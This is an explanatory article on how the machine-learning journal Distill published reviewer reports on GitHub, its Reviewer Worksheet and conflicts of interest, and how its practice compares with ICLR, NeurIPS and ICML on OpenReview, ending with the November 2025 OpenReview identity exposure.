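# Distill's open peer review: publishing reviewer reports alongside machine-learning articles

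## What Distill was, and what open peer review means

Distill was an online journal of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and it operated from 2016 to 2021. When it published an article, the reviews became public too, a rule that its instructions to authors stated without exceptions. Readers could see the referees' comments on the manuscript, the authors' reply and the editor's decision, which journals have traditionally kept private. Authors whose articles Distill did not publish could decide whether to share the reviews.

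### What peer review does

In peer review, researchers assess a colleague's work before a journal, conference or funder accepts it. *What is open peer review?* (Ross-Hellauer, 2017) distinguishes whether the work is sound from whether it is new or important enough for the venue, two judgements that referees usually make together. Some journals, such as PLOS ONE, ask referees to judge only soundness.

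Peer review spares readers papers that are not worth their time, catches some errors, and gives authors advice, which for a junior researcher may be the only detailed criticism available. It also certifies articles, so a university or grant committee that cannot judge an article for itself can at least see that referees passed it. Certification mattered a great deal to Distill's founders because of the unusual things they wanted to publish.

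An author sends a manuscript to a journal editor, who either rejects it immediately or invites a few specialists to read it. Each specialist writes a reviewer report, which sets out the paper's strengths and faults and often recommends a decision. The editor weighs the reports and then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. A revised version may go back to the same reviewers. At a conference, a committee working to a fixed schedule does the editor's job.

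In a 2008 survey of researchers, cited by Ross-Hellauer, 85% agreed that peer review greatly helps scientific communication, but only 32% thought the existing system was the best possible.

### Three ways to open it

*Ten considerations for open peer review* describes conventional review as anonymous, selective and opaque. Authors do not know who reviewed their paper (under "double-blind" review, the reviewers do not know who the authors are either), editors choose the reviewers, and nobody outside the process sees the reports. A venue can change any one of these features without changing the other two.

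With open reports, the venue publishes the reviewer reports alongside the article. The reviewers may still be anonymous, as they are in the reports published by the molecular biology journal EMBO Reports.

With open identities, authors and reviewers know who each other are, but readers may not learn anything about the review. In 1999 the British Medical Journal began telling authors who had reviewed their papers, and it began publishing the reports only later.

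Open participation lets people contribute to a review without an editor's invitation. Nature tried this from June to December 2006, letting authors post their submissions for public comment while invited referees reviewed the same manuscripts confidentially. Only 5% of authors took part, almost half of the posted articles drew no comments, and Nature judged the trial a failure.

All three are called "open peer review", which causes a lot of confusion. Ross-Hellauer collected 122 definitions of the term and found 22 different combinations of features. Open identities appeared in 110 of the definitions and open reports in 72, so a reader who sees the term without explanation is more likely to think of signed reviews than published ones. *Implementing is necessary*, a May 2026 article on the practice of open science, still lists several competing meanings.

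Distill committed to open reports. It also let readers raise objections after an article was published, a form of open participation that began only once the editor and invited reviewers had finished. The most similar conventional journal is probably PeerJ. According to its *Author Instructions Factsheet*, PeerJ conducts review in private, lets reviewers sign if they wish, and publishes the reviews of every article it accepts.

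An average review takes about four hours to write, by an estimate that Ross-Hellauer quotes, and most journals then archive it unpublished. If it is published, readers can learn what doubts the referee still had when the paper was accepted, the referee can get some credit, and beginners can see what a review looks like. It is less clear whether publication makes reviews better. Van Rooyen and colleagues, whose work Ross-Hellauer summarises, found that more people declined to review when their reports would become public, that those who agreed took longer, and that quality did not change. That research comes from medicine, and the results may have been different at a small machine-learning journal with unusually keen contributors.

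### GitHub and OpenReview

Distill ran its reviews on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A repository is an online folder that holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. It can be public or private, and only people the owner lets in can see a private one. An issue is a numbered discussion attached to a repository. Someone opens an issue to report a fault or ask a question, others reply, and someone closes it when the matter is settled.

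Programmers mostly use issues to track bugs, but issues also work fairly well for criticism of a manuscript. In the blog post *issue tracking*, a scientist describes receiving the journal eLife's reviews of a paper on influenza and entering each criticism as an issue. To close an issue, the scientist linked it to the exact change in the text that addressed it.

Distill posted whole reviews as GitHub issues. Its article "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" has its own repository, and Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / distillpub/post--multimodal issues and pull requests*, an automatically compiled index, lists its issues. Issues 1 to 3 are the three reviews, issue 4 is the authors' response and issue 5 is the editorial decision. In later entries, readers correct typos, and one points out that a figure does not match the text about it. Because issues belong to the repository, making it public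 published the whole exchange, and nobody had to prepare the reports separately. JOSS's *Editorial Guide* describes a similar process at that research software journal, where editors run reviews in GitHub issues with the help of a bot.

OpenReview is a web platform where conferences and journals run peer review. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst founded it in 2013. Each venue decides which submissions, reports and names to make public, and when.

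### Research debt

Distill focused on explanation and was full of interactive diagrams. Its reason for wanting referees lies in an argument that its two founders, Chris Olah and Shan Carter of the Google Brain research team, made when it launched. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares reaching the frontier of a field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. People accept the climb as a rite of passage, but Olah and Carter argue that much of it is avoidable, because researchers publish results without digesting them. This makes the field harder to learn for everyone who comes later, much as hurried code makes more work for later programmers.

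In a group of N researchers, each has to explain one set of ideas and understand those of the N − 1 others. If explaining takes effort a and understanding one colleague takes effort b, each person spends roughly a + bN. More effort put into an explanation leaves less for the reader to do, so raising a lowers b. A poor explanation does little harm in a small group, but as N grows, bN becomes the dominant term, until people specialise to protect themselves and the field fragments. Olah's blog posts had over 100,000 readers on average, so saving each reader one second would save close to 30 hours in total.

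Olah and Carter think few researchers write good explanations mainly because the work has no recognised career path, there are few places to learn it, and colleagues do not regard the result as a real research contribution. They grant that some researchers want their work to look difficult, but doubt that this motivates most good researchers. They base these views on their own experience and offer no survey or other data.

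Olah had personal reasons to believe it. On the blog he was about to leave, he reported that its articles had more than two million reads and that university courses used some of them, but that the work had still often felt "illegitimate" to him (colah, 2017). He also thought a personal blog was poorly suited to joint work because readers credit its owner. A journal would list all the authors at the top and be less prominent itself.

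### A real journal, on purpose

Researchers who made an interactive article or a visualisation often had to write a conventional "proxy paper" about it to get any credit. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* deplores this duplication of effort. Distill was meant to make proxy papers unnecessary by presenting unconventional work in a form that universities already recognised. It took an ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical, and gave its articles DOIs, permanent identifiers that other papers can cite. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, expected that a listing in Google Scholar would help authors receive academic credit. The journal also declined work that authors had already published elsewhere in much the same form, to keep people from mistaking a Distill article for a blog post about another paper.

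Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, was unimpressed. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), he pointed out that getting an ISSN is a clerical step that thousands of magazines complete. An ISSN does not certify that anyone competent has checked an article, so much of the plan depended on the referees. Public reports would let a sceptical hiring committee look up the refereeing for itself. The editors later described the original idea as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing, but by the time Distill (2021) announced that the journal was closing to submissions, they no longer believed that it worked.

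Distill's first article is dated September 2016, and several more followed before the formal launch on 20 March 2017. Carter and Olah (2017, *Distill*) announced the launch on Google's research blog as a collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Each of the three had a representative on the steering committee: Michael Nielsen from YC Research, Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017, *Distill*) and Shakir Mohamed from DeepMind (Mohamed and King, 2017, *Distill*).

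The money that the backers announced went to the Distill Prize, which Distill set up to reward clear explanation. The prize had an endowment of $125,000 and expected awards of $10,000 each. Olah put in $25,000, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended another $25,000. DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google supplied the rest. The prize was legally separate from the journal, whose editors were unpaid volunteers.

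Carter and Olah described Distill as an independent organisation. Anderson doubted this because he could find no record of a separate legal entity and Google owned the web domain. He also counted 21 Google employees and 12 editors of the journal among the 26 authors to date, though the 12 were three people counted once for each article they wrote. His concern still holds, because a journal whose editors write so many of its articles has to show that someone else reviewed them. Anderson nevertheless called review through GitHub issues "an intriguing way to conduct peer review".

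### What it published

By August 2018, Distill had published only 12 papers, but it had more than a million readers and its papers averaged 23 citations each (Distill, 2018). That average would have put it in the top 2% of the journals in a standard citation index. The editors thought this comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes little can more easily publish only what will be noticed.

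Distill's front page now lists 32 entries. Of these, 27 are single articles, on subjects from optimisation to handwriting, and two are editorials about the journal itself. Another is a discussion article, which contains six invited comments on a single paper and its authors' replies. The other two are threads, growing collections of short articles and comments on one research topic, so the number of separate pieces is higher than 32. In the discussion article and the threads, critics published their criticism as authors, which is different from releasing the referees' reports on an accepted article.

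Several of Distill's best-known articles are about interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. This requires research because a network learns by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings during training, and nobody can explain its behaviour just by reading those numbers.

"Feature Visualization" examines how networks build their understanding of images, and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" combines techniques that researchers had usually studied separately. "Activation Atlas" turns millions of a network's internal responses into a map. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) presents a version in which each grid cell shows an average of similar responses as a picture, with regions for electronics, buildings, food and animal ears. The thread "Circuits" explores what researchers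 can learn by reverse engineering one network in great detail. "Understanding RL Vision" applies related methods to systems that learn by trial and error, and "Multimodal Neurons" reports units that respond to the same subject in a photograph, a drawing or a written name. Olah is an author of all six. "Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines", by Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, is the main interpretability article on the list without a Distill editor as an author.

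## How Distill reviewed articles and made the reports public

### From submission to decision

Authors had to submit a complete article to Distill, which warned in its instructions that writing and illustrating one often took more than 100 hours. They prepared the article in HTML, put the files in a new GitHub repository and emailed the editors. The repository could stay private during review if they shared it with distillpub-reviewers, a GitHub account the journal used for refereeing.

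According to Distill's 2018 update, its software turned each draft into a working, password-protected web page and updated the page as the author changed the files. Authors could send the address to colleagues for early comments. Interactive articles need a preview like this because readers can't try features such as sliders on paper.

An editor first assessed whether the submission seemed to fit the journal, which took roughly one to four weeks. Peer review then took roughly one to three months, for a total of about five weeks to four months. According to the instructions, the length of both stages varied greatly depending on how quickly authors responded.

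The same editor led both stages and chose outside reviewers based on the perspectives the article needed. The instructions didn't specify how many reviewers were needed. Reports, replies and editing all went through GitHub issues.

Ecosyste.ms lists distillpub-reviewers as the account that opened all five review issues for "Multimodal Neurons", so reviewers did not have to post under their own GitHub names, which would have identified them. The index shows no comments under the reports, so the authors seem to have answered all three reviewers in one document instead of replying under each report. The five issues are numbered consecutively, so an editor may have collected the documents elsewhere and posted them together.

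### What became public and what did not

When Distill published an article, it made the article's repository public and moved it to Distill's own GitHub account for preservation. After that, the author could not remove a harsh report by deleting the repository that held it.

Reviews of published work were always public, and authors decided whether to share reviews of unpublished work. Distill's earliest articles had only informal review because the journal had not yet written a policy. The editors could also publish editorials, commentary and invited pieces without peer review if they marked them clearly. A public repository therefore does not prove that outside referees read the article.

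Distill turned down many submissions, including good ones that its editors thought other venues might publish. It published reviewer reports only for articles it accepted, so outsiders cannot see the reviews of rejected submissions unless the authors shared them. The published reports can show what doubts a referee had about an accepted article, but not whether the same doubts led Distill to reject another, or whether reviewers were harder on strangers than on the editors' colleagues.

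### Review after publication

The last stage, which Distill called post-publication review, had no end date. Any reader could open an issue in the article's GitHub repository, and Distill's moderators supervised the discussion. If the author did not address a significant issue, Distill could, at its discretion, display it in the margin of the article. This gave authors a reason to answer, since even readers who never visited GitHub would then see the objection.

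Readers could also send a pull request, a proposed edit that a repository's owner can accept or decline. By August 2018, readers had corrected typos this way and edited some articles more thoroughly, and a few had started discussions with an author.

Someone still had to act on the corrections. Ecosyste.ms lists six pull requests for "Multimodal Neurons", mostly to fix small errors, and all six were still open more than three years after readers sent them, as was an issue about a figure that did not match its text. Distill had stopped taking submissions by then, and an open entry may only mean that nobody updated its status, but the stage that the journal described as ongoing clearly depended on volunteers with other commitments.

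Readers' complaints and referees' reports are listed together as issues, so the number of issues is a poor guide to the amount of review. "Multimodal Neurons" has eight open issues in GitHub's list of Distill's 55 public repositories, but only three are reviewer reports. An introduction to graph neural networks has 20 open issues and an article on Gaussian processes has 19, but these counts are not a measure of how many referees each had. An article with no open issues may still have been reviewed, because the list leaves out closed issues. Some repositories do not contain articles, such as the one for Distill's web template, which has 45 open issues.

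### The Reviewer Worksheet

Reviewers scored submissions from 1 to 5 on each of the eleven items in Distill's three-part Reviewer Worksheet. The worksheet reached version 0.3 after comments from the research community. The journal encouraged authors to try it on their own drafts first.

| Part | What reviewers scored |
|---|---|
| Advancing the dialogue | Significance of the contributions |
| Outstanding communication | Structure; writing style; style of diagrams and interfaces; impact of diagrams, interfaces and "tools for thought"; readability, given the difficulty of the topic |
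| Scientific correctness and integrity | Support for the claims; critical evaluation of limitations; ease of replicating or falsifying the results; citation of relevant work; overall intellectual honesty |

Five of the eleven scores were for communication, which conference forms usually cover with a single judgement of clarity or presentation. Distill's reviewers scored the look of a diagram separately from its impact, so an attractive diagram that didn't help readers understand could score well for looks and badly for impact. An analogy or a better notation also counted towards impact.

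Reviewers gave each article a single score for significance, and they could give a high score for work that conferences tend to undervalue. Before scoring, they noted what kind of contribution the article made, and the worksheet listed better explanations, conceptual progress, new interfaces and social impact as well as new results. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about publishing a Distill article of the same name, Greydanus complained that a deep-learning paper was hard to publish without a table showing that its method beat all the others. At Distill, an article that only explained a known method could still score highly. Reviewers also judged significance relative to length, so that a short article on a narrow point would not score lower just for being short.

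In the part on integrity, reviewers considered how easily a lay person would understand the article's limitations, so a caveat that only specialists could follow would presumably have counted against the article. Conjecture was welcome if the author labelled it as such. For replication, reviewers could give credit for open code and for notebooks, which are web documents that let a reader rerun an experiment in the browser. By August 2018, more than 6,000 people had opened the notebooks in Distill articles, about 3% of those articles' readers.

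The worksheet does not define what separates a 3 from a 4, and for diagrams it refers reviewers to a style guide that Distill had not yet produced. It has no overall score and no box for recommending acceptance or rejection. Two reviewers could easily have meant different things by the same number, so the written comments probably mattered more to the editor than the scores.

### Two articles and their reviews

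*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) ends with links to its three reviews. Ruth Fong and Sara Hooker signed theirs, and the third reviewer stayed anonymous. Distill therefore published all three reports but let the reviewers choose whether to give their names.

The signatures are informative because both reviewers had worked on the problem. The article examines integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each pixel of an image contributed to a network's output. The method compares the image with a "baseline", an image that is supposed to contain no information. For pixel *i*, with value *x*ᵢ in the image and *x*′ᵢ in the baseline, the score is

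(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

where *f* is the network's output. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline into the real image. The integral adds up how strongly the output responds to pixel *i* along the way, and the method multiplies the result by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. If the two values are equal, the score is zero. With an all-black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale count for nothing, however much the network relies on them.

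One alternative in the article is a blurred copy of the image, an idea from earlier work by Fong and Andrea Vedaldi. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee liked it but warned that it favours pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours. They also discussed a test by Hooker and colleagues, which removes the supposedly important pixels from the training and test images, retrains the network and measures how much worse it performs. They objected that this requires repeated training and can mislead when two features carry the same information, since the retrained network can use the one that remains.

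Fong and Hooker refereed an article that borrowed from one of them and criticised the methods of both. They were well placed to catch a misunderstanding, but they also had some interest in how the article presented their work. Readers who know their names can weigh their reports with both facts in mind. They can't do this for the anonymous review, although its text is just as public.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* thanks all three reviewers for helping to substantially improve the original submission, but it does not list the improvements. Distill's repository for the article records 118 commits, or saved sets of changes, and anyone who wants to connect an improvement with a criticism has to compare the reports with that history. The published article shows the kind of candour that the worksheet rewards. It points out that the blurred baseline did especially well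 on a test that itself removed pixels by blurring them, and it concludes without choosing a best baseline.

In their 2018 update, Distill's editors used Gabriel Goh's article "Why Momentum Really Works" to show what open repositories could do. The article is about a technique that speeds up training by carrying part of each step over into the next. Readers can see how Goh changed it after publication, read his exchange with the reviewers, and look through early drafts to find where its ideas came from.

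In one example from that history, the editors describe how Goh discovered a gap in his own understanding while building an interactive diagram. Adding momentum flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues, the numbers that govern how fast training progresses in different directions, in ways he had not expected. The editors credit the diagram for this discovery, not a referee. A repository records every revision, whatever prompted it, so the improvements between the first draft and the published article can't all be attributed to peer review. Distill's editors were often responsible for a good deal of the improvement.

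### Mentoring and the 2018 reform

Distill began with a review process that its editors called "pretty radical." They knew that most researchers lacked the design skills for the articles Distill wanted, so they helped authors improve their submissions. This could take 20 to 80 hours per article, five to twenty times as long as writing an average review, and the editors did it on top of their research jobs.

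The editors soon had far more work than they could handle, and helping authors also interfered with their judgement. An editor who had spent weeks improving an article then had to decide whether to reject it. The 2018 update describes editors as paralysed by these two roles and acknowledges that some authors got slow, indecisive reviews as a result.

In August 2018 Distill dropped mentoring from its review policy. By default the change applied only to new submissions. The editors planned to put more effort into help that could reach many authors at once. They also recruited Arvind Satyanarayan, a specialist in data visualisation and human-computer interaction, partly because a larger team would have fewer conflicts of interest.

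Distill's editors kept giving authors feedback and mentoring after dropping the policy. When the journal closed to submissions in 2021, they still described this as its largest function behind the scenes. They no longer spent the 50 or more hours they had put into some early articles, but each article still needed a lot of work. They had also come to think that submission was too late for mentoring, because the author had usually settled the article's foundations by then.

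Greydanus's post describes the process from an author's side. The editors spent a lot of time teaching the skills and ways of thinking that the article needed, and Greydanus restarted the draft from scratch a couple of times. Going from the first idea to a final draft took about twice as long as for a conference paper, and Greydanus told future authors to expect review to take about twice as long too. Greydanus still recommends Distill, saying that the work makes people better researchers. This is the view of one satisfied author, whose article was accepted and who later helped draft the announcement that the journal was closing. Authors who waited months for a rejection may have felt differently. The editors were less positive in 2021, saying that they had wanted review to be fast and closely engaged, but that exhaustion had made it slow and much like review at an ordinary journal.

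### Editors as authors

The 2018 reform also dealt with conflicts of interest. Distill barred editors from taking part in the review of any article they had written or could not judge objectively. For such articles the journal appointed an acting editor, an outside researcher from the relevant field who was at arm's length from the authors. Distill had previously found acting editors through its steering committee, with a lot of help from Ian Goodfellow, but it needed them too often to keep asking. Under the new procedure the editors chose the acting editor themselves and recorded the name in the review log, which became public if the article did. Editors also had to disclose prior relationships with authors, which were inevitable in such a small field.

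Earlier in 2018 Kent Anderson had objected to how many of Distill's authors were its own editors or Google employees. Among other remedies, he suggested adding more of the usual structure of a publisher, such as an editorial board and a layer of management. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, replied that people already took Distill seriously and that conventional journals were the ones that needed to adapt. His reply defended the journal's reputation but did not address who was checking the editors' work.

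The editors responded to the complaint in 2021, without naming Anderson. They acknowledged that some people saw the editors' own articles in the journal as a sign of corruption, and that publishing them could look dubious even when someone at arm's length made the decision. In their defence, they said that few researchers cared about interactive explanation, so the same people tended to write for the journal and edit it. Some had become editors only after publishing there. They also said they had held back several editors' articles that they believed readers would have valued. They suspected that there were many silent, happy readers for every critic, although their evidence was the size of the readership and some informal praise.

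Close editing made the problem worse. Some editors contributed so much to a submission that its authors offered them co-authorship. This would have been fair credit for tens of hours of work, but the editor could then no longer decide on the article independently. Even if a colleague took over the decision, Distill would have one more article co-written by an editor.

The small size of the field plausibly explains the overlap between editors and authors without any favouritism. It does not explain Anderson's figure for Google employees, which the editors did not address in 2021. Readers can partly check the charge of favouritism in the published reports, which show who handled an editor's article and how critical the referees were. To find out whether editors were treated more leniently than other authors, readers would also need the reviews of articles that Distill rejected, including the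 editors' own.

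## How Distill's review compares with conferences and OpenReview

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers and rank at least as high as most journals in the field. Three of the most prestigious are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Distill published its reviewer reports, but some conference reports were also public while it was running, and the difference has mostly disappeared since.

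### What each venue makes public

NeurIPS (2026) requires reviewers to keep everything about the review process confidential. But once the conference accepts a paper, it publishes the reports, the discussion with the authors and the meta-review, which is a summary by the area chair, the committee member in charge of the paper. It was already publishing reports on accepted papers in 2019, when Distill was still taking submissions. People who call a conference's review "closed" often mean that the reviewing happens in private, not that readers can't see the reports later. ICML was closed in both senses until 2025, when it began publishing the reports on accepted papers.

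All three conferences use OpenReview, but each sets its own rules on what becomes public, and ICLR's are the most open. For its 2027 conference, ICLR took submissions until 16 September 2026 and made the anonymous reports public on 29 October. Authors then had two weeks to reply and revise their papers in public. After that, the reviewers and area chairs conferred privately, and decisions are due on 9 December.

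The table compares these rules with Distill's. The ICLR figures come from ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 conference, and the ICML figures come from a CSPaper forum post, *ICML 2025 Review Controversies Spark Academic Debate*. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) is the source for NeurIPS's rule on outside comments.

| | Distill (2016–2021) | ICLR (2027 conference) | NeurIPS (2026) | ICML (2026) |
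|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees reports during review | Authors, reviewers and editors, if the repository is private | Everyone, once the discussion opens | Authors, reviewers and organisers | Authors, reviewers and organisers |
| What the venue publishes afterwards | Reports, authors' reply, decision and revision history | Reports, comments and submitted versions | Reports, meta-review and discussion with authors | The same, plus the original submission |
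| Reports on rejected papers | Public if the authors choose | Always public | Public if the authors choose | Public if the authors choose |
| Reviewers' names | Public if the reviewer signs | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Comments from outsiders | After publication | During the discussion, under their own names | After the decision, under their own names | No provision in the call for papers |
| Volume | 32 entries in total | 19,525 submissions, 5,355 accepted (2026) | 21,575 submissions (2025) | 12,107 submissions, 3,260 accepted (2025) |

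Distill's rules were closest to those NeurIPS and ICML use today. Rao and colleagues call a venue "partially open" if it publishes the reports on accepted papers, lets rejected authors decide whether to publish theirs, and accepts public comments after the decision. Distill did all of this and also let reviewers sign their reports. ICML now also publishes authors' original submissions, so readers can see what changed, much as they can from the drafts in a Distill repository.

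The difference in scale is probably more important. ICLR 2026 needed 76,139 reports from 18,054 reviewers, or about four each. To find enough reviewers, ICLR now requires anyone who is an author on three or more papers to review at least six. No conference of this size could match reviewers to papers as closely as Distill sometimes did, or give each paper weeks of an editor's time.

Only ICLR publishes the reports on every paper it rejects, so outsiders can compare how it treats accepted and rejected papers, which they can't do for Distill. NeurIPS makes a rejected paper public only if its authors agree, and few do. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, collected the public NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 5% had been rejected, although NeurIPS rejects most submissions. The authors who agree are also unlikely to be typical.

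ICLR names authors even when it rejects their paper, and a paper that they withdraw after the deadline stays online. In a post about the 2027 rules, ICLR's chairs argue that people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to have their names attached to it, whatever the outcome. They think this is especially valuable now that AI tools make it easy to produce something that looks like a paper.

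Rao and colleagues surveyed 2,385 people in August and September 2025 and found that over 80% wanted venues to release the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27% wanted them to release all rejected manuscripts. The main worry was resubmission bias, where a reviewer who can see that one conference rejected a paper becomes more likely to reject it at the next. About 30% said they sometimes avoid submitting to fully open conferences. The survey may well understate this reluctance, because ICLR's chairs sent it to people involved in ICLR 2025, so anyone who always avoids ICLR was less likely to receive it.

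Rao and colleagues describe ICLR as letting outsiders comment anonymously, but ICLR's current guidelines require them to use their names. This could exclude many people, since 44% of the survey's respondents were willing to comment only anonymously and 24% were comfortable using their names.

### One paper at NeurIPS and in Distill

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, has public reviews from NeurIPS and public comments in Distill.

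An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a neural network. If an attacker changes the pixels of a dog photograph by amounts too small to see, a network that used to recognise the dog may classify it as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the network is often responding to faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help to distinguish cats from dogs. A network trained only to be accurate will use these patterns, which they called non-robust features, and an attacker can change them without changing what a person sees. Robust features remain useful when someone makes small changes to the image. Another explanation for the network's mistake is that it is a bug, a quirk of the trained network that has nothing to do with real cats.

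To test this, they altered training images until a network put each one in a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. They trained a second network on this set, and it correctly classified many ordinary images, so the invisible changes must have carried information that also applies to real cats. They built two such datasets, one with wrong labels picked at random and one in which every image of a given class got the same wrong label.

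NeurIPS posted the reviewer reports for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) on a public page. The first reviewer asked how the method avoided overfitting and why it used a particular measure of distance. The second found the paper technically sound but poorly organised, with essential definitions and algorithms in the appendices, and pointed out that two features can be useless separately but informative together. The third praised the experiments and asked, among other things, whether the result depended on how large a change the attack could make. After the authors replied, the first two reviewers raised their scores by one point and the third kept theirs the same. NeurIPS also posted the report of the meta-reviewer, who called it "a very good paper" and urged the authors to make the changes they had promised.

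Most of the feedback was about clarity and method, and no reviewer mentioned running an experiment. The reports are competent, and they probably made the paper easier to read. But answering the third reviewer's question about the size of the change would require an experiment.

Distill published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) in August 2019, three months after Ilyas and colleagues released their paper. Its introduction credits the idea for the format to Ferenc Huszár, a researcher who wrote discussions of papers on his blog. Chris Olah edited six comments from invited researchers, and Ilyas and colleagues replied to each. Some commenters spent weeks on the work. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each wrote their own version of the experiment on mislabelled images and got it to work. Nakkiran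 found that the effect survived many changes to the set-up, which partly answers the kind of question the third NeurIPS reviewer had asked.

Goh still suspected that the second network was learning partly from weak traces of robust features in the altered images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple classifier that could use only ten features known to be robust. Trained on the randomly labelled dataset, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 88% for a network that could use every feature. Goh concluded that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points, which weakened this piece of the paper's evidence. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, so the amount above chance is smaller, but a more powerful classifier might also have found more leakage. With the dataset that followed a fixed rule,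 the figure was 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh found no evidence of leakage there, which strengthened the paper's other piece of evidence. The paper's authors replied that they had designed this dataset partly to rule out the problem.

Nakkiran's objection was to the claim in the title. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fooled one network without containing anything useful to others. His attack changed an image *x* to reduce

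*L*(*f*, *x*, *t*) + averageᵢ *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x*, *y*)

where *L* measures how far a network's output is from a given label. The first term pushes the target network *f* towards the wrong class *t*. The second keeps ten other networks, *f*₁ to *f*₁₀, on the true class *y*. If a change would make the image look more like class *t* to every network, the second term works against it, so the attack has to exploit the quirks of *f*.

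In one version of the test, this attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network made the same mistake 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled its target 99.6% of the time and the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the training experiment with his own examples, the resulting network classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on the standard attack's examples. It had mostly learned the false labels, as a person looking at the images would expect. So some adversarial examples are bugs and others rely on real features, depending on the attack method.

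Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and promised to make this explicit in their paper. Their main claim was that fixing bugs would not be enough to remove adversarial examples, which is compatible with Nakkiran's result. They also ran new experiments in response to another comment, on style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. These suggested that the technique works best with the network layers that change least when the image is slightly altered.

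The Distill comments went much deeper, but the comparison isn't a fair test of the two review systems. Distill chose the paper because researchers around the world were already discussing it. Its editors invited people who were working on the results or knew the subject well, and published their comments as articles that others could cite. A NeurIPS reviewer is assigned a paper, has to help decide whether to accept it, and gets no publication for the work. Distill had no acceptance decision to make. The NeurIPS reports are public too, so publication alone can't explain the difference in depth, and the invitations, the time and the credit are better explanations.

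### Whether publication improves reports

The strongest experiment on publishing reviewer reports is a 2010 trial at the British Medical Journal, in which van Rooyen and colleagues randomly assigned papers to two groups. Reviewers in one group learned, after agreeing to review, that their signed reports might appear on the journal's website. In the other group, the reports went to the authors as usual. Reviewers in both groups signed their reports, so the trial tested the effect of publication separately from the effect of revealing reviewers' names.

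Editors and authors rated the reports' quality on a five-point scale without knowing which group each report came from. Across 471 manuscripts, the average difference between the groups was 0.04 points in the editors' ratings and 0.06 in the authors', and neither was statistically significant. Reviewers who expected their reports to be published spent about 25 minutes longer on them. Of the 1,039 people the researchers approached, 55% declined to take part before learning which group they would be in, so the trial can't show how many would have agreed to review under the usual rules.

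In 2019, Giangiacomo Bravo and colleagues published a study of five Elsevier journals that had piloted the publication of reviewer reports. They compared reviewing before and during the pilot, using 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017. Publishing the reports had no significant effect on people's willingness to review, their recommendations or how long they took. Only 8.1% of referees let the journals publish their names. The study was not randomised, so other changes over those years could have hidden an effect, but it covered several journals and many more reports than the BMJ trial.

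Rao and colleagues used AI to assess 4,244 machine-learning reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The ICLR reviews were about 6.5% more correct and 2.2% more complete, with no significant difference in how well reviewers supported their criticisms. Both conferences publish the reports on accepted papers, so the study compares two degrees of openness and cannot show what would happen if a closed conference opened its reviews. The conferences also have different organisers and review procedures, either of which could account for such small differences.

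Reviewers are more optimistic than these results suggest. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, 48% said that the possibility of their reviews being published gave them more reason to write a good one, and about 15% disagreed. Reviewers may try harder, as the extra 25 minutes in the BMJ trial suggest, without producing reports that editors rate more highly.

There is better evidence that open reports help readers, though it is self-reported. About 75% of respondents sometimes found public reviews or comments useful for papers they had neither written nor reviewed. Around 70% of PhD students said public reviews had helped them learn to write their own, compared with about 40% of professors. The share of authors who said comments from outsiders had helped them improve a paper fell from about 60% in a similar 2013 survey to about 30% in 2025.

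### The OpenReview exposure of November 2025

A third of the reviewers in the survey feared that someone could identify them when a conference released their reports. Less than three months after the survey closed, a fault in OpenReview's software exposed the identities of many reviewers.

ICLR learned on 27 November 2025 that a fault in OpenReview let people retrieve the hidden names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, or 45% of the conference, and the data was circulating online. The next morning, ICLR found that a commenter had publicly posted reviewers' names on 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and ICLR also received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. Some people may have known about the fault since 11 November.

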